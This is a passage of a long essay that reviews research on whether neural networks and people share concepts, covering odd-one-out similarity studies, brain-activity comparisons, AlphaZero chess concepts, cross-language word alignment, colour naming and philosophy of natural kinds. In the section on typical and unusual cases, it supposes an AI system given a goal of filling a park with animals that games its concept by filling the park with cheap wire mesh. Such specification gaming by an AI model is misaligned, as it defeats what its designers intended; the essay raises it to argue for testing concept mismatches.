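In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and chooses the one least like the other two. The remaining two are the pair the participant considers most alike. The third object provides context for this judgment. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Averaging over many third objects measures how similar two things seem to people in general.

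Most of the recent studies use THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, too many to test in full. The main collection contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, which covers about 0.44% of the possible triplets.

To predict the rest, researchers look for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices. They give each object *i* a list of weights *x*ᵢ, one for each dimension, and don't allow negative weights. The similarity Sᵢⱼ of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that a participant pairs *i* with *j* and leaves out *k* is

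exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

A program starts with random weights and adjusts them until they predict the choices well. It also keeps as many weights as possible at zero, so that each object has only a few dimensions. People then look at the objects with the highest weights on each dimension and choose a label for it, such as "animal" or "red".

Suppose these are the only two dimensions. A dog has weights (1.5, 0), a lobster has (1, 1) and a fire engine has (0, 1.5). The lobster has a similarity of 1.5 to each of the others, while the dog and the fire engine have a similarity of 0. The formula predicts that 45% of people will leave out the fire engine, 45% the dog and 10% the lobster. If we delete the "red" dimension, the prediction for the fire engine rises to 69%. A participant who never considers colour will therefore make noticeably different choices.

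People often disagree about the odd one out, so no model could predict every choice. On the THINGS triplets, the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, is about 67%, and guessing would score 33%.

### What language models leave out

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the 4.7 million triplets to GPT-3.5 as object names with short descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs. They extracted 66 dimensions for each system, the same number that earlier work had found for people. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's strongly matched a human dimension, with a correlation above 0.4. The systems and people shared dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport.

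Only people had dimensions for white, red and black, and for several shapes, such as tubes and spheres. The AI systems had narrower dimensions that people lacked, including ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues suggest that people can tell vegetables from nuts but treat both as food when they judge similarity.

In the study, Gemini's dimensions predicted 63.4% of its own choices, and people's dimensions predicted 64.1% of theirs. These figures don't measure how much Gemini and people agree. To measure agreement, the researchers used all the triplets that 48 of the objects can form, made a table of similarities for each participant group or model, and correlated the tables. The correlation with people was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, a small model that accepts images, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1, which read only text.

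The missing colours could be a result of the test, because people saw a photograph of a particular red object while GPT-3.5 read a general definition of it. More specific descriptions would make its choices more like people's. But Gemini saw photographs too, and it also had no dimensions for red or black. A lack of information about colour doesn't seem to be the explanation, since *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that models can estimate how strongly people associate particular colours with particular concepts. A model may have the information that lobsters are red but not use it when comparing a lobster with a fire engine.

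Other sensory features may be missing altogether. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 word meanings. Models that had learned only from text matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor features. This could matter for a goal about comfort or pain, though perhaps not much for one about diamonds.

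A language model's concepts may also depend on the task used to test them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three tasks: listing an object's features, choosing the odd one out, and rating how similar two objects are. People's answers implied much the same structure in all three. The language model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the distances implied by people's lists, but its similarity ratings accounted for only 32%.

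That result is from 2023, and Du and colleagues found a related problem in later models. They calculated similarities for each model from its choices and again from its internal activity. The two sets correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choices were also much closer to people's (0.70) than its internal activity was (0.42). Human-like answers are therefore not enough for an engineer who wants to attach a goal to a concept inside a network, because the engineer has to work with the internal activity.

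### Networks that go by appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the method to VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so for each triplet they took the two photographs that produced the most similar internal activity as its choice of pair, and the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 of each THINGS object.

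The similarity tables of VGG-16 and people had a correlation of 0.55. Two experts classified 70 dimensions extracted for the network and 68 for people, without knowing which were which. Most of the human dimensions were about what a thing is or what it is for. A larger share of the network's dimensions than of the human ones were about how things look, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks had the same bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions.

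Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret. The researchers highlighted the parts of a photograph that contributed most to a dimension, generated images that scored as high as possible on it, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds to see whether the score changed as expected. These checks mostly supported people's labels for the dimensions. The differences became clear only when the researchers looked for photographs that scored high on a human dimension and low on its closest counterpart in the network, or the other way round. The network's "animal" dimension gave very low scores to some photographs of animals and high scores to cages and mesh. It may be a dimension for "animal, or cage, or mesh", much as a brain state could represent "cow, or horse on a dark night", though an engineer who relied on the usual checks would have labelled it "animal".

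VGG-16 is far behind current networks, but a larger network isn't necessarily more human-like. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the size and design of vision networks had essentially no effect on how well they matched people's judgements. The training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well but did worse with sports equipment and royal objects.

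In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested where newer vision networks differ from people. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of triplet, with five people judging each one. A network scored a point when it chose the same item as the majority. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

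| Photographs in the triplet | Networks before extra training (%) | Networks after extra training (%) | One person with the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| One category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Before any extra training, the networks were good at matching photographs of the same kind of thing, but much worse at picking the odd one out of three different kinds of thing. One network, an image classifier, scored only 36% on triplets of different kinds, barely better than guessing. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This makes sense, since a classifier has to distinguish lizards from lettuces, and representing lizards as more like dogs than lettuces doesn't help with that.

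The best score on these triplets, 57%, came from DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels or captions. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because nobody trained the network to group lizards and dogs together as animals. But people took and selected the photographs, and DINOv2 agreed with the majority less often than a typical person did.

The middle column of the table shows the results after the networks were trained to imitate people. The researchers first took SigLIP, a network that learns from pictures and captions, then multiplied its representations by a matrix and added a constant. On THINGS, this raised its agreement with people from 44% to 62%, or from about a third to about 85% of the way between guessing and the noise ceiling. This adjustment can't add information about a picture, so SigLIP must already have represented most of what people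 use to judge similarity, but given it different weights. The researchers then used the adjusted network to label ten million new triplets and trained other networks on the labels.

The extra training also made the networks better at recognising objects from a single example and at handling unfamiliar photographs. Their uncertainty became more like people's too. People take longer over triplets they find difficult. Before the extra training, the networks' uncertainty about broad categories had almost no correlation with how long people took, and afterwards the correlation was about 0.5.

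These results support a modest version of the hypothesis. Networks seem to pick up the information that human concepts require, but ordinary training doesn't reliably organise it as people do. Networks with different training objectives had quite different representations at first, and these became much more alike after all the networks were trained on the same simulated human judgements. In this case, much of the common structure came from people, not only from the world.

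Training on language doesn't seem to remove the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable system in the study, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks, but substantially worse than the networks with extra training. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of a large Llama 3 model to predict the THINGS choices, and its predictions fell short of the noise ceiling. Later systems may do better, but so far making models bigger hasn't been enough to close the gap.

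### Do language models have tighter categories than people?

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people's categories depend heavily on such differences. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models represent these differences. It compares the representations in more than 40 models with people's answers in three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

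The study first used a standard algorithm to sort each model's representations into clusters, then measured how well the clusters matched people's categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. At their best layers, the models averaged about 0.55. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word lists from before modern language models, which give each word one fixed set of numbers, did about as well. The broad categories seem easy to recover from the way people use words. This is weak evidence that more capable minds converge on human concepts, because much less capable models matched people's categories about as well.

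The models did worse on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item is. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that best separated categories did even worse on typicality.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a set of categories C for items X by

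L = I(X; C) + β · (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category),

where a lower score is better. The first term is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is. Dividing eight items into two groups of four takes log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, while dividing them into four pairs takes 2 bits. Using more categories increases the first term but reduces the distances. With β set to 1, the models' clusters always scored better than people's categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress their concepts aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that are more flexible.

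The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The clustering algorithm is designed to minimise the second term, while the human categories weren't chosen to do that, so the clusters would have had an advantage even if the models represented concepts exactly as people do. The typicality result doesn't use this formula, but it does depend on reading concepts from distances between representations, and for Qwen2-VL that method gave a less human-like picture than asking the model. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because outsiders can't inspect their representations.

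### What can a match with brain activity establish?

Brain scans provide evidence about people's representations that doesn't depend on what people choose. Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany nerve activity. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions.

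Researchers compare a model with these recordings in two main ways. One is to measure how similar a brain region's responses are for each pair of photographs, do the same for the model's representations, and correlate the two sets of similarities. The other is to predict the response in each small cube of brain tissue from the model's representation of each photograph, fitting separate weights for each cube.

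Du and colleagues used both methods on the dimensions they had extracted from people's and models' choices. In the comparison of tables, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as people's own, and Gemini's about 85%. When the researchers fitted weights for each cube, GPT-3.5's figure rose to about 90% and Gemini's to nearly 100%. The second method is more forgiving because the fitted weights can correct for a model that gives a dimension too much or too little importance. The odd-one-out studies suggest that this difference in importance is one of the main ways networks differ from people.

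*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* summarises several studies in which a language model was given only the captions of photographs, and its representations of the captions matched the brain activity of people looking at the photographs. The matches were strongest in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Captions list the people, animals and places in a scene, so the result suggests that these visual regions respond strongly to the same things. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that these representations align with those of large language models.

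But a model can match a brain region by capturing only a small part of what the region represents. Suppose that half the variation in a region's similarity table depends only on whether each photograph contains a person. A model that represents nothing but this fact would correlate with the region at √0.5, or about 0.71. The correlation would show that the model and the brain have something in common, but not what it is or whether the brain uses it. Mahner and colleagues, for example, chose VGG-16 partly because earlier work had found that it corresponds well to human brain activity, yet its "animal" dimension included cages and mesh.

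*Universal dimensions of visual representation* considers whether networks resemble the brain because of features that all sorts of networks learn from natural images, rather than because of any particular design. It examined over 200,000 dimensions and found some that recur across networks with different designs and tasks. Some of these recurring dimensions reflect meaning as well as simple visual patterns. If the dimensions that networks have in common are also the ones they share with the brain, this would be much better evidence for natural abstractions than a correlation between one network and one brain region.

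### Images that only a network recognises

All these comparisons use ordinary objects and photographs. A harder test is to search for inputs on which a network and people disagree. In the study of vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activity in one layer matched the activity produced by, say, a photograph of a dog. Every later layer then receives the same input as it would from the photograph, so the network can't distinguish the two images.

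People often couldn't recognise metamers made from late layers. Changes to the networks helped but didn't eliminate the problem, and how well a network predicted brain activity was a poor guide to whether people would recognise its metamers. Other networks also tended to have trouble with the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from something they all share. The mismatch is therefore weaker evidence against natural abstractions than the images might suggest, but an engineer still has to work with one particular network and its peculiarities.

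Networks also use information that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered photographs very slightly so that a network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog as a cat, and then relabelled the photographs to match the network's mistakes. To a person, the photographs just looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on them learned to classify unaltered photographs reasonably well. The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict what a photograph shows, even though people don't use them.

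This is a problem for the claim that every capable mind will end up with a concept for whatever predicts well. Wentworth could reply that these are regularities of photographs, not of cats, and that a system with more kinds of evidence would rely on them less. That seems plausible, but a system that gets its evidence through cameras would still have some reason to use them.

*MAME*, a 2026 study that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, found that people and networks agree strongly on high-level features but differ on low-level ones. It also cites experiments on networks trained to resist small alterations, in which changes aimed at high-level activity also altered what people saw. So late layers don't always differ from people as much as the 2023 results suggested. Tests like these require access to a network's internal activity, so outsiders can't easily repeat them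 on the most capable commercial systems.

### Can people learn a concept that only a machine has?

A mismatch between people and a network can mean that one side hasn't learned a concept or that it can't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, separated these possibilities using AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't.

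The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared this activity along different lines of play and searched for a direction that separated those lines using as few numbers as possible. They kept only concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to contain something that appeared in the representations of AlphaZero's games but not in those of human games, and another AI system without the concept had to be able to learn it and use it to choose moves.

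The researchers turned these concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in examples of each concept, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose in new positions. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans.

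The grandmasters had lacked these concepts, or at least hadn't applied them in such positions, but could learn them. Only four grandmasters took part, and because the study compared their results before and after the lesson, some of the improvement could have come from practice. The selection process also favoured concepts that are easy to teach. AlphaZero may well have others that no person could learn, and the study can't rule this out. Schut and colleagues suspect that many of the new concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess, which would make them easier for an expert to understand.

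A concept that people have and the AI lacks is the more serious gap for aiming a goal. The extra training that Muttenthaler and colleagues gave to vision networks suggests that machines can partly fill this gap as well, given enough human judgements. AlphaZero's case suggests that if an AI's concept of a diamond differed slightly from the engineers' concept, the engineers might be able to learn the AI's version from examples and decide whether the difference matters. But the grandmasters learned from positions that the researchers had already selected to illustrate the concept. The engineers would need examples that fit one concept but not the other.

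### Typical cases and unusual ones

The similarity scores in these studies reveal little about where networks and people disagree, because they are averages over ordinary things and a rare disagreement hardly affects them. VGG-16 and people usually agreed on the photographs that best represented each dimension, and Mahner and colleagues found the cages and mesh only because they looked for them.

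Average agreement with people is a reasonable guide to how well a system will work if it only sorts photographs. If its concept of an animal matches people's on 9,990 photographs out of 10,000, it will make ten mistakes, and most users won't notice. But suppose the system has the goal of filling a park with animals, and one of the ten mistakes is counting wire mesh as an animal. Mesh is cheaper than animals and easier to maintain, so a system that looks for the easiest way to score well could fill the park with mesh, even though it agrees with people on the other 9,990 photographs.

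When a concept is used to specify an AI's goal, searching for cases where the network and people disagree is more informative than finding a high correlation between their representations. If the goal involves a diamond, engineers could test the system's concept on glass replicas, synthetic diamonds, a diamond ground to dust and a photograph of a diamond held in front of the camera. They would also have to decide the right answers, and they might not all agree on whether the dust still counts as a diamond.

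## Do people share the same concepts with one another?

If some engineers think diamond dust is still a diamond and others don't, there is no single human concept for their AI system to match. Wentworth and Lorell think people's concepts mostly match, and they cite as evidence the fact that "language works at all" and the way children learn words.

### What a child needs before hearing a word

As Wentworth's example of the word "apple" showed, a word has far too many possible meanings for a child to learn it by brute force. He and Lorell conclude that a child must do nearly all the work of finding things a word might refer to before hearing the word.

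Suppose a child starts with K wrong guesses about what a new word means, and each example rules out all but a fraction *q* of them. After *m* examples, about K · *q*ᵐ wrong guesses remain. If K is 1,000 and *q* is 0.1, four examples leave 0.1 wrong guesses on average, so the child will usually know the word. If K is a million, four examples leave 100. Learning a word from a handful of examples therefore requires a short list of possible meanings. The list must also include what adults mean by the word, so the meanings children consider have to overlap with the ones adults use.

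Real examples are often less helpful than this. *Partial Word Learning from Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* points out that most of the ways people use words around children don't reveal the meaning well. A parent may say "we need apples" on the way into a shop full of fruit. If each example rules out only 10% of the wrong guesses, a child who starts with 1,000 of them needs nearly 90 examples to do as well as before. So children who learn slowly from many vague examples might start with a longer list of guesses than Wentworth and Lorell suppose. But even thousands of examples wouldn't make brute force possible, so the main conclusion still holds.

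It's less clear where the short list comes from. Young children tend to apply a new word to other things of the same shape, and Smith and colleagues found in 2002 that this habit develops with exposure. Children may therefore get part of the list from the words they already know. Other restrictions come from human biology. *Mind Melds*, a study of how language affects people's concepts, gives the example that nobody's concept of blue extends into the ultraviolet, because humans can't see it. An AI system with an ultraviolet camera would not have this restriction. The study also reports that verbal labels make people's representations more alike, so sharing a word might lead people to share a concept, as well as the reverse.

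Successful conversation is also weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. For example, two friends can meet under "the big tree" even if only one of them thinks a palm is a tree, as long as the big tree is an oak. Everyday talk is mostly about cases that people would classify the same way even if their concepts differed.

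### How many concepts of a penguin are there?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about ten animals and the other half about ten politicians. Each participant compared the others in the set to one target, such as "finch". The other nine animals form 36 pairs, and for each pair the participant chose the animal more similar to a finch. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time.

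A clustering program then grouped people who gave similar answers, adding another group only if it explained the answers much better. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The estimated probability that two random people had the same version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, the researchers used a method that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form, the estimate for a large sample is

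S + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where S is the number of groups found, *f*₁ is the number with only one member and *f*₂ is the number with two. If a sample contains ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is 10 + 16/4 = 14. A refined version of this formula gave estimates of up to 50 versions per word.

A second experiment by the same team supported the result. This time, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. The program found 6 to 11 versions of each animal and 6 to 16 of each politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

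Some of the other numbers are harder to interpret. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people in the first experiment averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a fraction *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half, so the 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement. The number of versions of each concept is also uncertain, because a clustering program will divide people into groups even if their concepts vary gradually.

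The experiments are good evidence that people differ in stable ways and don't realise it. Participants guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with their answer, even when almost nobody did.

Still, most of this variation is about what penguins are like, not about which animals are penguins. Someone who thinks a penguin is more like a whale than a finch could point out the same birds at a zoo as everyone else. If an AI system had the goal of keeping a colony of penguins alive, it wouldn't matter much which person's concept it learned. The differences would matter if the goal depended on a trait that people judge differently, such as how graceful a seal is.

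### Does "dog" mean the same thing in every language?

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used word representations computed from each language's Wikipedia, which place words that occur in similar contexts close together. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", for example, they found the 100 English words closest to "beautiful", translated them into French, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to "beau". The similarities did not match especially well. For instance, "colourful" had a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", while "multicolore" had a similarity of 0.22 to "beau". They scored the alignment of the two words as the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

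Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "branch" only 0.12. For comparison, English words averaged 0.53 when the researchers compared two collections of English text. Words for things people can see and touch didn't align any better than abstract words, which counts against the idea that everyone takes the same concepts from the same physical world.

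Languages aligned better if their speakers had similar cultures, lived near each other or spoke historically related languages. Together, these factors explained 36% of the variation between pairs of languages, so the low scores aren't just noise. But Wikipedia articles in different languages cover different subjects, so some of the variation may come from what people write about dogs rather than what they mean by "dog". Thompson and colleagues found similar results with film subtitles. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other.

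Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found instead that concrete words align better than abstract ones. The result held in a comparison of 10,000 words in 35 languages, which used every pair of words instead of only the closest neighbours. It also held in English essays by 38,500 people with 35 native languages, who had all answered the same set of questions. The correlations between concreteness and alignment were about 0.8, but they come from averages over ten groups of words, so concreteness would predict the alignment of a single word much less well.

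Lewis and colleagues think Thompson's team missed the effect because they used fewer words and only close neighbours. When they repeated the earlier analysis, they found a small effect that grew as they added words and comparisons. (They describe the small effect as negative, which conflicts with their main result and may be a slip.)

They also found that languages group words into similar clusters, such as foods or parts of the body, but arrange the clusters differently. This resembles the dispute over whether neural networks place the same items close together but differ in large-scale structure. The finding is fairly encouraging for giving an AI a goal about food, but less so for a goal that depends on how food relates to religion.

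How much agreement researchers find also depends on how detailed their comparisons are. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared 53 languages using 13 broad dimensions, including colour, taste, number and emotion. The average correlation between languages, after a standard transformation, was 0.63, but it was 0.33 when they compared words' close neighbours in meaning, as Thompson and colleagues had done.

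Fu and colleagues then asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 everyday concepts on the same 13 dimensions. A pattern common to everyone accounted for about 66% of the variation, and differences between languages for about 4%. The remaining 30% presumably reflects noise and differences between individuals, which would fit Marti and colleagues' finding that speakers of one language can differ a lot. Differences in climate predicted differences between languages better than culture did, but the study covered only eight languages, so adding more could easily change this result.

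People may share abstract concepts less closely than it first appears. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* describes an attempt to identify, from brain activity, which concept English and Mandarin speakers were thinking about. Accuracy for "causality" was 0.89 within English and 0.80 within Mandarin, but only 0.62 across the two languages. Mandarin speakers also interpreted "equality" more in its mathematical sense, and English speakers more in its social sense. The samples were small, so these differences could be specific to the people tested.

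### Why colour words form a family

Colour is a good test case because researchers can show everyone the same samples. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages draw their basic colour words from a small universal set and add them in a partly fixed order. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes their later World Color Survey, in which about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named the colours of 330 chips.

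Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain the pattern as a trade-off. A vocabulary is simple if its words carry little information about the exact colour a speaker has in mind, and accurate if a listener can work out the colour from the word. An efficient vocabulary minimises

I(M; W) − β · I(W; U),

where M is the speaker's mental representation of the colour, W is the word and U is the colour itself. The first term measures complexity and the second accuracy. As in the formula that Shani and colleagues used to score language models' categories, β sets the balance between them.

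As a simplified example, suppose there are eight equally common shades, numbered 1 to 8 from light to dark. Each word covers an unbroken range of shades, and the listener guesses the middle of the range. Like Shani and colleagues' formula, the example uses average squared error instead of the information measure of accuracy.

| Number of words | Complexity (bits) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
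| 1 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose we score each vocabulary by its complexity plus β times its error, where lower is better. Of these four vocabularies, one word is best when β is below 0.25, two words between 0.25 and 1, four between 1 and 4, and eight above 4. The best vocabulary therefore depends on β, but most possible vocabularies are bad at every β. For example, if one word covered the odd-numbered shades and another the even-numbered ones, the complexity would still be one bit, but the error would be 5, hardly better than with one word for everything.

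Communities that need different amounts of accuracy should therefore have different vocabularies from the same small family. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies are close to the best possible trade-off, and that small changes in β explain much of the variation between languages. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains new categories in sudden steps, roughly in the order that Berlin and Kay proposed. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), by the same researchers, argues that colour naming depends both on perception and on which colours people most need to talk about, which may also differ between communities.

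Speakers of a single language also vary in how they name colours. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza people of Tanzania, named only about half of 23 coloured tiles on average. Across speakers, each tile received about eight different names. Yet when a speaker gave several tiles the same name, those tiles all fell within one universal category 74% of the time, compared with 85% for Somali speakers. Each Hadza speaker had some of the universal categories, but none had all of them.

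In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game in which one network has to communicate a colour to another. The networks developed vocabularies with a balance of accuracy and complexity very similar to that of human languages. The researchers conclude that efficient colour categories don't depend on human biology. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns how words divide up a range of colours, not which colour differences a mind can perceive. A machine that saw ultraviolet could have an equally efficient vocabulary with different boundaries.

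### Names for living things

Plants and animals seem an even better case for the hypothesis, because species differ in many ways at once. An animal with feathers usually has a beak and wings too. By analogy with Berlin and Kay's work on colour, Brown proposed in 1984 that languages add general words for animals in a partly fixed order, with words for fish, birds and snakes before a word for mammals. If Brown is right, a language without a word for mammals is at an earlier point in the same sequence, rather than dividing up animals in an unrelated way. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy to animals and human-made objects.

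Thompson and colleagues found only moderate alignment for animal words, but this need not conflict with the folk classification work, because they measured what people associate with animals rather than which animals the words refer to. Two languages can have words for exactly the same dogs, even if one community hunts with them and the other keeps them in flats. Consistent with this, animal words aligned better between societies that get their food in similar ways.

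### Which concepts vary least?

The best-aligned words in Thompson and colleagues' study belong to small, tightly organised systems. For example, close relatives differ mainly by sex and generation, and five and ten have the same relation in every language that counts in tens. But counting in tens and dividing the year into twelve months are human inventions. Agreement about them partly reflects people adopting the same conventions, so it is only limited evidence that an independent mind would arrive at them.

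Words for quantities are harder to explain by borrowing. If many people ride a heavy bike to work, then many people ride a bike to work. With "few", the inference runs the other way: if few people ride a bike to work, then few people ride a heavy bike to work. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) discuss the proposal that every simple quantity word in every language supports one of these two kinds of inference, or combines two meanings that do. "An even number of" does neither, and according to the proposal no language has a simple word for it. They explain such patterns by showing in computer models that the meanings languages use are easier to learn or more efficient for communication.

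People without a simple word for "an even number of" can still understand the idea. A commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay by Wentworth and Lorell, argues that people have far more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate far more than they have established words for. Thompson and colleagues deliberately chose words that dictionaries can translate. Studies of common words therefore probably make human concepts look more alike than they are.

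The evidence suggests that people agree most about typical examples of physical things and the best examples of colours. They agree less about what those things resemble, and less still about abstract ideas (moral concepts raise further problems). People also agree less about borderline cases of a category. Marti and colleagues cite 1973 work by the linguist William Labov, who found that people put the boundary between cups and bowls in different places and disagreed most about unusual shapes.

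This supports the hope of a shared anchor for ordinary cases. An AI system that learned any common human version of "diamond" would recognise the stone in the vault. In borderline cases, though, a system that matched one engineer's concept exactly would disagree with another engineer's, so somebody has to choose which version to use. Courts do this when a law depends on an ordinary word. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. The dispute was about what counted as a vegetable, since people already agreed on which things were tomatoes.

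## Do abstractions belong to the world or to the observer?

Botanists group tomatoes with fruit because of how they grow, while cooks group them with vegetables because of how people eat them, and neither is wrong. If all concepts depend on their users' purposes in this way, an AI system with different purposes could model the world accurately and still lack the concepts its designers used to state its goal. The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the world itself favouring some groupings over others, and philosophers were arguing about whether it does long before AI researchers took up the question.

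### Green, grue and real patterns

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue." A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two words fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2051.

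Whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue", so blue if examined before 2050, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Goodman favored "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions. This is a fact about the history of a language, so a mind with a different history would have no particular reason to agree.

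Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced the preference to an "innate flair" for natural kinds, the groupings that supposedly exist in nature whether or not anyone names them. In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, a creature rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some built-in standard of similarity, it could never form a habit, because everything would seem equally alike. Natural selection presumably favoured animals whose standard led to good predictions, so the flair is some evidence about the world, though mostly about the parts that affected those animals' survival.

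Another philosopher, Richard Boyd, argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins share a shape, a song and a diet because they have common ancestors and breed with one another, and a robin that lost its song would still be a robin. Wentworth's answer about tree DNA has much the same form. But Boyd also thought that the clusters worth recognising depend partly on what scientists in a given field are trying to explain, so the observer still has a role.

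Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's habits. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list every point, "whether or not anyone can concoct" that description. His examples are pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and he then adds random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can instead give a short rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Identifying one dot takes log₂ 900 ≈ 10 bits, so the list takes about 90. If half the dots are wrong, no description is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, so there is no pattern.

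Goodman's problem arises again here, because a description can be short in one language and long in another. But the shortest description in one general-purpose programming language is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest in another, and that number is the length of a program that translates between them. The difference hardly matters for a huge amount of data, but it can matter a lot for one concept learned from a few examples.

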